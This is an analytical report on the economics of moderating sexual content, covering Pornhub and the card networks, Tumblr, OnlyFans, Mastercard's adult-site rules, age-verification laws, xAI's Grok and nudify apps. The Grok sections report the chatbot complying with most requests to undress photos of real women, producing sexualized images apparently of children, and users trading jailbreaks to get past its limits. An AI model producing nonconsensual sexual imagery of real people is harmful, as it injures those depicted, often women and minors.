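The company could have afforded better checking. Based on the complaint's figures on video length, watching in full every video longer than five minutes uploaded to Pornhub in 2019 would have taken at least 587,000 hours, a year's work for about 330 full-time moderators. Assuming each moderator cost $50,000 a year, the total would have been about $17 million, less than 5% of the company's 2020 subscription revenue.

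The team that ran the free sites could also overrule the compliance staff. In November and December 2020 they removed 1,900 videos, mostly for child abuse or lack of consent, and the free-sites team restored more than half. Earlier that year, after the BBC reported on non-consensual videos on Pornhub, a senior member of the free-sites team declined to remove them because doing so "hurts us . . . when our competitors allow it".

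Some of the FTC's evidence is weaker. Many of its examples come from channels run by professional studios, and a lurid title or a coercive storyline doesn't prove that a performer was underage or unwilling.

### Why the card networks succeeded where victims failed

Ferguson writes that Aylo changed only when hosting abuse "endangered its bottom line". The complaint's account of 2020 mostly supports him. MindGeek, as Aylo was then called, began auditing its sites early that year, after Visa and Mastercard threatened it with fines and termination. In June Mastercard threatened a $400,000 fine over one studio's channel. MindGeek took the channel off Pornhub and Pornhub Premium but left the same videos on its other sites. An audit then identified 35 channels for removal. MindGeek suspended them but restored most once the threat had passed, and banned only five.

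In August 2020 MindGeek told a bank that handled its Mastercard payments that it reviewed all flagged videos within 24 hours, although more than 600,000 were still waiting for review. Like Meta in Japan, MindGeek controlled what the enforcer could see instead of fixing the problem. It enforced its rules a little under the threat of fines, but the loss of card payments led to the purge.

The amounts at stake explain much of the difference between MindGeek's responses to card networks and to victims. Its free sites earned more than $300,000 a month, or about $3.6 million a year, from "teen" videos, a category that also included lawful videos of adults. A 1% chance of losing $350 million in subscriptions is an expected loss of $3.5 million, about the same amount. A complaint from a victim put only one video's income at risk. Between 2016 and 2019, Pornhub received more than two dozen removal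 requests from women whom the studio GirlsDoPorn had filmed after promising that the videos would stay private. Pornhub typically removed the video but kept the studio's channels until October 2019, after prosecutors had charged the studio's owners with sex trafficking.

The government's penalty came almost five years after the purge and was much smaller than the loss of card payments. Aylo agreed to pay Utah $5 million, about five days of its 2020 subscription revenue, and will owe another $10 million if it breaks the terms, according to the Utah Attorney General. It must verify the age and consent of everyone in a video before publishing it, and outside auditors will check its compliance every two years for a decade. 404 Media reported that Aylo already did much of this. But the order is permanent, unlike the card networks' rules, which the networks can relax at any time.

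The card networks' behavior also fits the threshold model. If a network kept 0.2% of each payment, for example, $350 million in annual subscriptions would earn it $700,000, so even a small risk of liability would outweigh the income. But the risk had to be real before the networks acted. Visa and Mastercard kept processing Pornhub's advertising payments for about 20 months after the cut-off. They stopped after a federal judge, Cormac Carney, refused in July 2022 to dismiss Visa from a lawsuit over abuse videos on the site.

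Visa and Mastercard both cut off MindGeek's advertising arm, TrafficJunky, six days after that ruling, according to The Logic's *Why MindGeek was tough to quit for Visa and Mastercard*. Mastercard (2022) said the ruling had made it aware of advertising revenue "outside of our view", although Patriquin had reported on those payments six months earlier.

### Tumblr and OnlyFans

Apple removed the blogging platform Tumblr's app from its store in 2018 over child sexual abuse material. Tumblr responded by banning all adult content from December 17, including lawful material it had previously allowed. Its traffic fell 29%, from 521 million visits in December to 369.5 million in February, according to IFLScience's *Predictably, Tumblr’s engagement figures tank after porn ban*.

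Tumblr's daily visits fell about 21% from December to February, after adjusting for February's three fewer days. The true effect of the ban on adult content was probably larger, because the December figure already includes two weeks under the ban. An earlier study classed up to 22% of Tumblr's users as consumers of adult content. Statista reports that a spokesperson called the ban "the right decision" for long-term growth.

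OnlyFans, where viewers pay creators directly, had built its growth on adult performers. On August 19, 2021, it announced that it would ban most sexual content from October 1. Its founder, Tim Stokely, told the Financial Times that banks were the reason (The Next Web's *OnlyFans founder now blames banks for its porn ban* (2021)). He said that Bank of New York Mellon had rejected every wire transfer to the company, that JPMorgan Chase aggressively closed sex workers' accounts, and that Britain's Metro Bank had also refused service. On August 25, after an outcry from creators, OnlyFans suspended the ban, saying it had "secured assurances" (Fortune's *OnlyFans tries to win back its spurned lovers* (2021)).

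The banks may not have been the only reason for the ban. Fortune (2021) noted that in June OnlyFans had reportedly shown investors plans to grow without nudity, and that it launched a nudity-free version two days before announcing the ban. OnlyFans therefore had a motive to drop adult content to attract investors, and could have used the banks as an excuse. But if investors had been the main reason, assurances about payments probably would not have ended the ban within six days.

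Each company's response depended partly on how much of its business was at stake. Tumblr could lose a fifth of its visits and remain a general blogging site, and Pornhub could delete its unverified videos and still sell pornography. OnlyFans would have lost the performers who had driven its growth, so it had the strongest reason to bargain with its suppliers. Its creators' sexual content was also generally lawful and within the site's rules, unlike the videos that had caused Pornhub's trouble.

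### Mastercard's rules for adult sites

In April 2021 Mastercard extended its demands from one company to the whole adult industry (Verdeschi 2021, *Protecting our network, protecting you*). Card networks mostly work through acquirers, the banks that collect card payments for merchants. The networks set rules for the acquirers, which impose them on the websites they serve.

Mastercard's 2021 rules require acquirers to ensure that adult sites verify ages and identities, review content before publishing it, and have procedures for complaints and appeals (Patriquin (2021), in *Mastercard now requires merchants to show 'documented consent' for adult content*). Sites must check everyone who appears in a video as well as the uploader, and must have documented consent. The rules took effect on October 15, 2021. They also affect dating sites and social media that accept adult uploads, according to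 the AVP Association, a trade body for age-check companies.

The rules address the weakness of MindGeek's old system, which let a video earn money until enough people complained. They also cost small sites and obscure performers more relative to revenue. At $20 an hour, paying someone to watch a ten-minute video once costs $3.33, which is little for a video that earns hundreds of dollars but more than the entire income from one that earns $3.

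### The objection to payment cut-offs

Critics object that supplier cut-offs also remove lawful content and sex workers' income, and that nobody elected the card networks. In August 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a coalition that included sex workers' groups asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard. The ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) calls Mastercard's 2021 rules an unfair business practice that causes sex workers substantial harm they cannot avoid, with no demonstrable benefit.

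The Pornhub purge shows how much lawful content a cut-off can take down. Between June and December 2020, MindGeek audited its free sites and removed about 356,000 videos for child abuse or lack of consent. It then purged 10.5 million, roughly 30 times as many, because it didn't know who had uploaded them, without establishing that they were illegal. Many were probably harmless, although others surely included abuse the audit had missed.

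The cut-off also hurt performers who had followed the rules. Verified performers kept their videos on Pornhub, but customers could no longer pay for them by card. The Logic's *Sex workers suffer the fallout from MindGeek’s controversies* calls these performers collateral damage and quotes one, Amber Haze, who disliked many of Pornhub's practices but needed its traffic. *The Impact of Mastercard's Adult Content Policy on Adult Content Creators* (Webber, 2022), a survey report published by an industry group, calls payment services "essential utilities" and says losing them is devastating for sex workers.

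A company fined by a regulator can appeal to a court, and voters can replace the legislators who wrote the law, but a performer who loses card payments has no similar recourse against Visa and few other networks to turn to. The objection about power extends beyond pornography, because the networks could do the same to any lawful business that attracts bad publicity. By Stokely's account, the banks refused to serve OnlyFans because of "reputational risk", a much vaguer standard than illegality. Even the AVP Association, whose members stand to gain from Mastercard's rules, said that a multinational company can have far more power than almost any national government.

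Visa's chief executive, Al Kelly, replied that Visa "does not make moral judgements on legal purchases", Vice reported in 2022. He pointed out that customers could still use Visa cards at MindGeek's studio sites, which feature professional adult actors. In response to the ACLU, Mastercard told 404 Media that it had shared its plans with child protection experts before introducing the rules and had later reviewed them with members of the adult industry. It called allegations of bias against adult creators "demonstrably untrue".

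Kelly's reply doesn't address the complaint of Pornhub's verified performers, whose sales were also legal. But it is hard to argue that payment pressure did no good in 2020. Victims, journalists and campaigners had complained for years, and MindGeek began reviewing its library only when the card networks threatened the company. The benefit of the 2021 rules is less certain, because Pornhub had already made its biggest changes.

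The critics' strongest point is that the networks kept Pornhub cut off even after it deleted most of its library, which left it little to gain from them by improving further. Published conditions, with notice and a way for companies that meet them to regain service, would put the same pressure on violators and do less damage to everyone else. Mastercard's 2021 rules are closer to that model than the 2020 cut-off was.

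### Where the viewers and advertisers went

The manager who worried about competitors in 2020 was partly right. Madio and colleagues found that over the six months after the purge, visits rose 10% at MindGeek's large rivals and 55% at small "fringe" sites. Many fringe sites host pirated videos, and some are malicious. People found the fringe sites through search engines and through aggregators, which collect links to other sites.

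In absolute terms, the large rivals grew most, gaining 27 to 43 million visits a day, while the fringe sites gained 6 to 7 million. MindGeek lost 25 to 28 million. Together, its rivals gained more than it lost, so either some of their growth had other causes or people who left Pornhub visited several sites instead.

Advertisers could move just as easily. Six days after the card networks dropped TrafficJunky in August 2022, a reporter for The Logic created an ad campaign with the same offensive keywords on a portal run by WGCZ, the Czech company that owns the rival sites XVideos and XNXX.

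The videos themselves don't seem to have moved to other major sites in large numbers. XVideos had 9.75 million videos both the day before the cut-off and the following June, while XNXX's total fell from 8.8 million to 8.7 million. These totals could hide some turnover, and they leave out fringe sites. But they suggest that people whose videos disappeared from Pornhub in the purge often benefited, even though most of the viewers went elsewhere.

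US age-verification laws provide a second test. Since January 2023, 25 states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub blocked visitors from most of those states, while XVideos and XNXX ignored the laws. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Google searches by comparing each state that passed a law with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site were down 51%, searches for its main non-compliant rival were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, were up 23.6%.

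Those percentages have different bases, so they don't show how many viewers switched. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured viewing time directly, using a panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose devices recorded the sites they visited. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites before the restrictions, 50 were on sites that never complied, and these continued as before. The sites that complied kept 30 of their 50 hours through VPN use and lost 20, of which 10 moved to non-compliant sites and 10 stopped.

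The panel covered mostly desktop computers and did not capture private browsing, so the exact split may differ on phones, where most people watch pornography. It also included only adults, although the laws aim to protect children.

Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25, whereas Madio and colleagues found fast growth among fringe sites. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because a site that Madio and colleagues counted as fringe could still be in the American top 25. The circumstances also differed. The purge removed a kind of video that many viewers wanted, and some searched widely for it. XVideos and XNXX, two of the largest sites, stayed open to everyone under the state laws, so viewers had little reason to look further. Florida and other states have since sued the two sites for not complying.

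## How Grok came to depend on sexual content

Unlike Pornhub, which was always a pornography site, Grok started as a general chatbot. Sexual content became a large part of its use after its developer, xAI, loosened the chatbot's limits in 2025. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with companies such as OpenAI, and built Grok into X, formerly Twitter, the social network he had bought in 2022. xAI acquired X in March 2025. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

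### What the traffic estimate measures

Grace Kay and Theo Wayt reported in The Information in June 2026 that two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role play and other sexual activity (quoted in Gruber 2026).

An estimate from two employees is weak evidence, and "traffic" could mean requests, tokens or computing time. A video takes far more computing than a text reply, so the sexual share would probably be higher by computing time than by requests. Kay and Wayt add that many of the most popular posts on forums for Grok users are pornographic, but people tend to post what they find remarkable. Even so, the gap between Grok and ChatGPT is large. Games and role play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 study, and requests for images and other media of every kind reached only 8.8% by September 2026.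 If the two employees' estimate was twice the true share, sexual content would still be more than a quarter of Grok's traffic.

The estimate also doesn't measure violations, because xAI permits much of this use. Grok has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. Musk has said that in the United States, Grok's adult settings allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". A user may therefore request a topless picture of a fictional woman but not of a classmate. The violating share is smaller than the sexual share, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

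Permitted sexual use makes the rules harder to enforce because permitted and prohibited requests are hard for a filter to distinguish. A strict filter would also refuse many customers paying for something xAI allows, which raises the cost of a wrongful block. In the threshold formula, suppose a violator brings in $100 and costs the company $400. If a wrongful block costs $50 in goodwill, the company blocks when it is 33% certain that a user is a violator. If the goodwill cost is $200, because the innocent customer came for sexual content and will leave for good, the threshold rises to 50%.

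xAI has not published the share of Grok's revenue that comes from sexual content. It could be lower than the share of traffic, since a few heavy users can produce most of a service's activity. But in January 2026 X restricted image generation to paying accounts. If that rule still applied in June, the pornographic images and videos in the employees' estimate came mostly from paying customers. Some of them would presumably have subscribed anyway, for Grok's other features.

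### How xAI loosened its limits

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, described how the change came about. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Some of these sources were anonymous, and former employees may have grievances. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

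In the spring of 2025, xAI asked the staff who helped shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Musk left his government post in May and became a constant presence at xAI's offices. According to two people, he championed a new metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok, in meeting after meeting.

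This metric gives heavy users more weight than a count of users does. Suppose 95 people use a chatbot for three minutes a day to look things up, and five people spend 90 minutes a day in sexual role play. Those five are 5% of users but account for 61% of the active time. A feature that makes them stay 20% longer adds 90 minutes a day, while one that makes the other 95 stay 20% longer adds 57.

xAI also deliberately made a sexual product. Weeks after Musk's return, the company released Ani, an AI companion drawn in the style of Japanese animation. The Post obtained its instructions from the Grok website's source code. They told Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", to expect the user's undivided adoration and to be "always a little horny". Instructions for other companions called for a connection that would leave users "breathless and wanting more right now".

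xAI also changed how it trained Grok. It had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing outputs, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, according to two people. One worker on the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine. This person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If that is roughly right, xAI's staff had evidence of the problem more than six months before it became a scandal.

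Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people. X's filters found child sexual abuse material mostly by matching uploads against a database of known images, so they could miss images Grok had just created. In June, a post on X complaining about the undressing of real women got more than 27 million views. X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

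xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens, according to the Post's interviews. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, contrasts this with an outside estimate of 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year, which works out to about 28 million or more users per safety employee. The comparison somewhat overstates the neglect, because this team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, and X had moderators of its own. But a few senior leaders had most of the remaining responsibility for preventing widespread harm, and three of them announced their departures in early December 2025.

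Much of this fits xAI having few ordinary customers to lose. Grok had long ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps, and SpaceX admits in its prospectus that its AI products have a limited number of customers compared with some competitors. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that AI companies were trying to show growing user numbers and products that people would pay for. Larger companies limited sexual images, which left demand for them unmet. xAI had marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject.

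### Three million images in 11 days

In December 2025 xAI built its image editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account alter photographs other people had posted. Users started replying to women's pictures with instructions to put the women in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. David Thiel, the former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-altering services.

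The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that has long criticized X, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images from December 29 to January 8, or around 190 a minute. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in those 11 days and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. About 65% of the sample counted as sexualized, and CCDH applied that share to the total.

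The CCDH's broad definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and the researchers did not look at users' requests, so they could not tell how many pictures showed a real person who had not consented. Three million is therefore too high as a count of abusive images, but it also leaves out images that users made in the separate Grok app, where the public couldn't see them.

The CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of the images from the 11-day period appeared to show children, and the Post reported it that way. Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which turns an estimate into a minimum and a visual judgment into a legal category. The estimate implies that the CCDH's sample contained only about 100 such images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Guessing the age of a person in an AI-generated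 picture adds more uncertainty, and not every sexualized image of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That could be true even if the CCDH's estimate is right, since a child shown in a bikini in a sexual pose isn't naked. He also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts gets around its limits, "we fix the bug immediately". But many of the users who undressed women on X simply asked Grok to do it, and the Post's source on the image team put Grok's compliance rate at 90%.

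X put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's safety account as saying that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face consequences. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a user for the first time, a man in South Carolina whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Lawsuits can deter some users, but one lawsuit is negligible next to an estimated 23,000 images, and few individuals could pay for the harm they cause.

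### What a paywall does to incentives

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. On January 9, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, and critics accused the company of making money from abuse. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia's attorney general later argued in court that the change did not stop users from making sexualized images and "simply made that generation profitable".

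In the threshold formula, the margin r is negative for a free user who makes prohibited images and positive for a subscriber who makes the same ones, which shows why critics objected. The table assumes a free violator costs the company $5, a subscriber brings in $100, and a wrongful block costs $50 in goodwill in both cases.

| Borne cost of a violator | Threshold for a free user | Threshold for a subscriber |
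|---|---|---|
| $200 | 18% | 60% |
| $90 | 32% | none: the company keeps even certain violators |

If the company bore the lower cost, it would block a free user on moderate suspicion but, because of the paywall, would never block a subscriber for the same conduct.

A paywall also prevents a lot of harm, because most people won't pay. Suppose a million free users who make prohibited images cost the company $5 million, and one in 20 subscribes once there is a paywall. The number of violators falls by 95%, but the company now earns $5 million from the 50,000 who remain, which gives it a reason to keep them. They are likely to be the most determined violators, much as Meta's surcharge drove out the least profitable scammers and kept the others.

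Free users were worth something to xAI even before January, because they added to the usage figures that Musk was promoting, so the paywall changed xAI's incentives less than the table suggests. The paywall also has an advantage if the company uses subscribers' payment details, which make violators easier to identify and sue.

Within about a week of introducing the paywall, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, would be able to use Grok to show a real person in swimwear, underwear or similarly skimpy outfits "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". xAI would do the same in the Grok app. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that on January 15 Ofcom called X's measures a "welcome development" but continued its investigation.

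The geographic condition fits the model closely. xAI would restrict the images where the law penalized them and could keep allowing them elsewhere, although a woman in a photograph suffers the same harm wherever the user lives. Musk said Grok's principle is to obey the laws of "any given country or state", which also makes the company's safety investment depend on what each legislature has prohibited.

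Later evidence suggests the block was incomplete. The Post found that users in the United States could still create such images in the Grok app after the announcement. Virginia alleges the same about the app and the website, and argues that X's January statements about its safeguards were misleading. It also alleges that users openly traded "jailbreaks", prompts that get around an AI's limits, and that Musk's companies were slow to respond. In June 2026 an investigation found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Some of these could be old images that nobody had deleted, but leaving them up would still be a failure of moderation.

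Some of Grok's problems came from its instructions, which would have been easy to change. According to Virginia, Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily implying that someone is underage. Both instructions are reasonable in many conversations, but in an image editor that undresses people on request, they require Grok to be more certain before it refuses, in the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

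The company says it has since tightened its protections. In a November 2026 statement to the Associated Press, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that such content and explicit images of real people made without consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police. After the scandal, xAI also advertised new safety jobs, including one building software to detect abuse and protect children.

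### What it has cost the company

The immediate commercial effect seems to have been good for xAI. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than on the same days in December, according to figures the Post cites from the research firm Sensor Tower. Grok entered the top ten free apps in Apple's store, and Musk boasted that it was reaching first place in "one country after another". Part of the growth may have come from a new model that Musk was promoting, or from curiosity that soon faded.

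Longer-term data are sparse. SpaceX's prospectus reports about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features as of March 31, 2026. Vergnolle cites 83.5 million for late 2025, but that is an outside estimate, so the two figures can't establish a growth rate. They show no sign that users left in disgust, perhaps because most use of Grok is private.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, warns that the Spicy and Unhinged modes carry "heightened risks", including nonconsensual imagery, lawsuits and a backlash from users or advertisers. It adds that new laws could force SpaceX to restrict or discontinue "less constrained modes", which could reduce its number of customers and hurt the AI business. The warning confirms that SpaceX sees commercial value in the looser modes, but it isn't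 a forecast, because companies list even unlikely risks in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

SpaceX's litigation reserves are harder to interpret. The company had set aside $530 million for potential losses as of December 2025, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, only partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualized images. By August 2026 the figure was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists privacy and patent disputes among the cases that SpaceX described alongside that figure. A reserve can shrink because the company has paid some claims or because it now expects to lose less. SpaceX says it will defend itself vigorously, according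 to Economía Digital's *Musk provisiona 354 millones en SpaceX por litigios con X y Grok* (2026).

If a tenth of the August reserve is for Grok's images, that is about $12 for each of the CCDH's 3 million sexualized images. This is surely more than xAI earned from a typical image, especially as many of the users paid nothing. If xAI had expected this cost in 2025, a strict limit would have been cheaper. It may have underestimated the cost, or thought that faster growth was worth more than the lawsuits. The warnings from X's safety staff make ignorance a weak excuse, but xAI could have known that something might be illegal without knowing how much it would cost.

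The $354 million reserve is small relative to the size of the business. *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $737 million a year earlier. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the division's revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the division takes in $354 million in a little over four days.

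Most of the growth has little to do with chatbot users, however. Gerut attributes it to leases of computing power, the purchase of the coding tool Cursor and reported deals with Anthropic and Google, as well as Grok. Sexual content can therefore make up most of Grok's traffic and still be a small part of the division's revenue. In that case, SpaceX could now give up the prohibited part and still come close to its forecasts. xAI probably could not have done so when it was an independent company trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

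SpaceX also has more to lose than xAI did. US federal agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025, and it needs licenses from governments around the world to operate Starlink, its satellite internet service. A foreign government that is angry about Grok can put pressure on Starlink. In August 2024, before the companies merged, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country because of a dispute with X.

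### Lawsuits over the images

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and xAI under their consumer protection laws. More states are investigating, according to *Musk’s SpaceX Slapped With Lawsuits Over Explosion of Sick Images* (Thompson, 2026). Both lawsuits rely heavily on press reports, so they add little independent evidence about what happened inside xAI.

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, so the penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If a court counted 1% of the CCDH's 3 million images, the penalty would be $75 million. But Virginia claims that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, so a court might instead count the few misleading statements or the potentially many customers who were misled.

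Virginia also wants the companies to give up any "ill-gotten gains", and Oregon makes a similar request. This remedy would reduce r, the margin in the threshold formula. If xAI were certain to have to hand over whatever it earned from violators, r would fall to zero, and any borne cost would make blocking a known violator worthwhile. In practice, a court would first have to separate the subscriptions of people who made prohibited images from all the others, using records that xAI would hold.

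Individuals have also sued. SpaceX's prospectus mentions proposed class actions over the images, and Vergnolle cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. xAI would not be able to simply treat the penalty for disobeying such an order as a business expense.

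### Investigations in Europe and Britain

Governments reacted to the images within days, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. The formal investigations have been much slower. The table gives the status of the main European and British ones in early December 2026.

| Investigator | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok on its platform | Opened in January; no decision |
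| Ofcom | Whether X protected British users from illegal content | Opened January 12; narrowed October 14; no provisional finding |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Use of Europeans' personal data, including children's, by Grok on X | Opened in February |
| French prosecutors | Suspicion that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value | Reported in March |

Britain's data protection regulator and California's attorney general have also opened investigations. The US Federal Trade Commission is examining chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers, but that inquiry covers several large companies and isn't about the image scandal.

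In February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The relevant duties in Britain's Online Safety Act apply to services where users share content with each other, such as X. They don't cover making a fake nude in private with a chatbot, even though the picture may end up on other sites. If X is strict and the Grok app is not, users can move from X to the app and stay with Musk's companies.

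Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records one improvement so far. Ofcom found that in certain circumstances, accounts without proof of age could still see pornography on X. The fault was specific and easy to correct, and X fixed it at once. In October, Ofcom set aside the part of its case concerning children's access to pornography, without making any finding. It is now focusing on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent.

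Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it. A judge would have to find such an order proportionate, whereas Visa and Mastercard needed no court approval to cut off Pornhub.

The European Commission's case falls under the Digital Services Act, like its case against Meta over scam advertising. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the law mentions Grok as a risk. One concludes that X has the risk of child sexual abuse material under control and classes its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or a related system. She seems right about the image editor, which worked through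 posts on X, but the standalone app is a harder case.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches unrelated to Grok's sexual content, including the misleading design of its paid blue checkmark. In the Grok case, X faces the same maximum fine as Meta, 6% of worldwide annual revenue. If the Commission counted the whole AI division, 6% of the revenue from the second and third quarters of 2026 alone would be about $610 million, well over the August reserve. It isn't clear whether the Commission would count revenue from computing leases or Cursor, or whether it would go beyond the AI division and include SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

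Delay weakens all of these threats. xAI gained downloads in January 2026, and by December neither Ofcom nor the Commission had imposed a fine over Grok. Vergnolle questions whether new laws, such as the EU's ban on nudification tools that took effect that month, are the best answer when regulators have not yet enforced the existing rules. She also says the US government is putting heavy pressure on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less.

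App stores could act much faster. SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that Apple or Google could remove its apps for breaking their content rules, which would significantly limit its reach. Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok over the sexualized images. Grok stayed in the store and kept its Spicy mode, whereas Tumblr banned all adult content after Apple removed its app.

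## Nudify apps and the companies that supply them

A customer of a nudify service uploads a photograph of a clothed person, usually a woman or girl, and pays for a fake nude with a subscription or a package of credits. The person pictured may be a classmate, a colleague or a celebrity, and usually doesn't know. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-protection organization, 6% of young people said someone had targeted them with AI-generated intimate images, according to *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Santiago Lakatos, an investigative researcher, cites a Spanish survey in which one in five young people said this had happened to them as minors.

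Meta could drop all its prohibited ads, about a tenth of its revenue, and remain very profitable. A site that sells only fake nudes may forbid non-consensual images in its terms, but if it enforced that rule, it would lose nearly all its income and have to close. It also has no legitimate customers who might leave in disgust.

Penalties don't give such a site a reason to police itself either. If they exceed its income, the operator does better to shut down or reopen under another name than to pay for a filter that would leave the site without customers. Any restraint has to come from governments or from the site's suppliers, which earn almost nothing from it.

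### Hosts, logins and payments

Lakatos led the online publication Indicator's July 2025 audit of 85 nudify websites. The team reviewed the sites by hand and inspected their source code. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers log in with a Google account. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

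According to WIRED's coverage of the audit, the 85 sites together averaged 18.5 million visits a month and earned an estimated income of up to $36 million a year. The upper figure works out to about $424,000 per site and 16 cents per visit. If the sites had spent all of that income with Amazon, they would have provided less than 0.01% of its revenue.

A supplier may have reason to keep customers worth so little. The threshold formula compares the margin with the borne cost, and a host's borne cost may be even smaller. Victims rarely know which company delivered the site's pages, and the host's other customers never see those pages. The formula also leaves out the cost of finding violators among millions of accounts, many of them opened through an automatic form.

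A supplier may also doubt that refusing service would achieve much. A site that loses its Google login can ask customers for an email address instead, and one that loses its host can rent another. Losing card payments would hurt more, as it hurt Pornhub, but the intermediaries help sites get around that too. In August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to leading technology and financial companies to demand action (Sherman, 2026, *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*).

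Some companies continued to supply nudify sites after the publicity. Later in 2025, Indicator found that five of the top ten nudify sites it tracked used Cloudflare and six accepted Google logins. One popular nudify service was also paying X for a blue badge.

### Why the app-store totals differ

The Tech Transparency Project, which campaigns to hold large technology companies accountable, tested apps from Apple's and Google's stores three times in 2026. Its staff uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked each app to undress the women or put their faces on naked bodies. The January results are in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the April results in *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, and the October results in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify*. The download and revenue figures are lifetime estimates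 by the analytics firm AppMagic.

| Report | Apps found | Downloads | Apps' revenue | Apple removals | Google removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47 Apple, 55 Google (64 different apps) | 705 million | $117 million | 27 | 31 |
| April | 18 Apple, 20 Google in the main searches | 483 million | $122 million | 15 | 7 |
| October | 135 different apps | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 25 | 6 |

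The project's revenue figure rose thirtyfold in six months at least partly because its testing became broader. In the first two rounds, it searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and used only free features. In October, it used 14 search terms, including "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", tested the first 15 results for each, and paid for some premium features.

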